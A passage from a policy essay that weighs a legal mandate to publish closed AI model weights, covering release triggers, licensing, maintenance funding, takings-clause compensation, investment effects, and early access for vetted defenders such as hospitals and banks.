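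A fixed delay works only while the gap between open and closed models stays about the same. A rule could instead require publication once a voluntary open model had matched the closed one on agreed tests. The Biden administration's 2025 rule used a similar comparison when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Waiting for a match would keep the added risk small. The serious flaw is that if China stopped publishing its models and nobody else took over, no open model would catch up, and the duty would lapse just when users needed another supplier.

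The law would also have to specify what "release" includes. A file of weights is of little use without the code that runs it and a description of how text is converted into the model's input. Outsiders would need the training data to trace faults, and both the data and the training code to build a successor. Developers would resist releasing either. Congress would also have to choose a licence and specify which version of the model must be released. The licence matters because, as Motif's ban on commercial use shows, a company can publish weights and still withhold much of their value. The choice of version can affect safety. Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark extra safety training, and a law requiring release of the exact model that customers use might have prevented that.

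Somebody has to pay to maintain released weights. If the law required only publication, users would get the weights as they stand, just as a FOIA requester gets a record as it stands. Congress could require the developer to correct serious faults for a few years, but a company that resents the duty will do the minimum. A public fund could pay outside maintainers instead. Hedlin would spend public money earlier, by promising to pay American developers when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He estimates that this would take tens of billions of dollars. The government could require maintenance in the contract, and developers would be free not to take part.

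Exemptions for national security, personal data and public safety would be hard to avoid, so the important choice is who applies them. A developer judging its own model would have a strong incentive to find a risk that justified withholding the weights. A government agency would need skilled testers and a deadline, or models would stay in review until they were obsolete. Independent evaluators, as Gupta, Fuller and Speer suggest, would need protection from companies and officials who wanted a particular answer.

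### Compensation, trade secrets and investment

A developer forced to publish a closed model would probably sue. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing data submitted under a promise of secrecy could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the law was not, because by then Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply for a licence anyway.

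That reasoning favours mandates that apply only to future models and offer something in return. The Manhattan Institute's bargain fits, since a company can refuse the antitrust protection it offers. A law that required companies to publish any AI model they sell would be more open to legal challenge. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court rejected the idea that permission to sell an ordinary product is a special favour for which the government may demand property.

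Compensation could be very expensive, because courts usually award the market value of what the owner has lost. A closed model's value comes from the sales it brings in while nobody else has it. That value may be many times the cost of the chips used to train it.

The effect on investment depends heavily on how long release is delayed. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and stays useful for a year. It earns $150 million a month after running costs while its weights are private, and $30 million a month once other companies can host it.

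| Publication | Earnings over the year | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1.8 billion | $800 million profit |
| After nine months | $1.44 billion | $440 million profit |
| After three months | $720 million | $280 million loss |

These figures are invented, but they show why a developer might accept a long delay before publication and abandon a project if the delay were short. The price of a given AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so an old model loses most of its commercial value even if it is never published. Publishing late therefore costs developers less than it first appears.

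A mandate to release weights would, however, make AI companies compete with free copies of their own products. GIS vendors once complained about having to compete with GRASS because it was free. Gupta, Fuller and Speer report that the leading AI companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. With the weights, a rival could train a model to match the full set of probabilities behind each word, not just the text.

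Developers who release weights voluntarily already face a problem of this kind, since some struggle to raise capital. Hedlin argues that the government's promise to pay for open models could bring these developers more private funding. Hedlin also suggests that closed companies sell them distillation rights, so that open developers could legally train on the best models' outputs. A mandate would remove the disadvantage of being open by requiring every developer to be open, but investors could then put less money into frontier models or back developers in countries without the rule.

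### Late release or access for vetted defenders

A law could combine late release with early access for chosen defenders. A developer would first give the model to hospitals, banks and software maintainers, then publish it once they had used it to repair their systems. The 2026 order already has some of the necessary parts. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

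Used alone, vetted access keeps the weights under the developer's control, so it can end a partner's access if the partner misuses the model or loses the file. It also protects the developer's income. But someone has to pick the partners. In August it was unclear who would qualify under the framework or whether foreign governments could. A large bank with lobbyists is more likely to get a place than the volunteers who maintain a free engine for VistA, even though a flaw in that engine could expose several hospitals.

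Late release needs no list of approved users and eventually reaches those volunteers. But it gives them nothing during the delay, and attackers get the weights on the same day they do. Commey's model suggests that a head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute. A combined rule could therefore tie publication to the progress of repairs rather than a date. Officials would then need to know how many systems people had fixed, and a slow hospital or a neglected library could delay the release for everyone.
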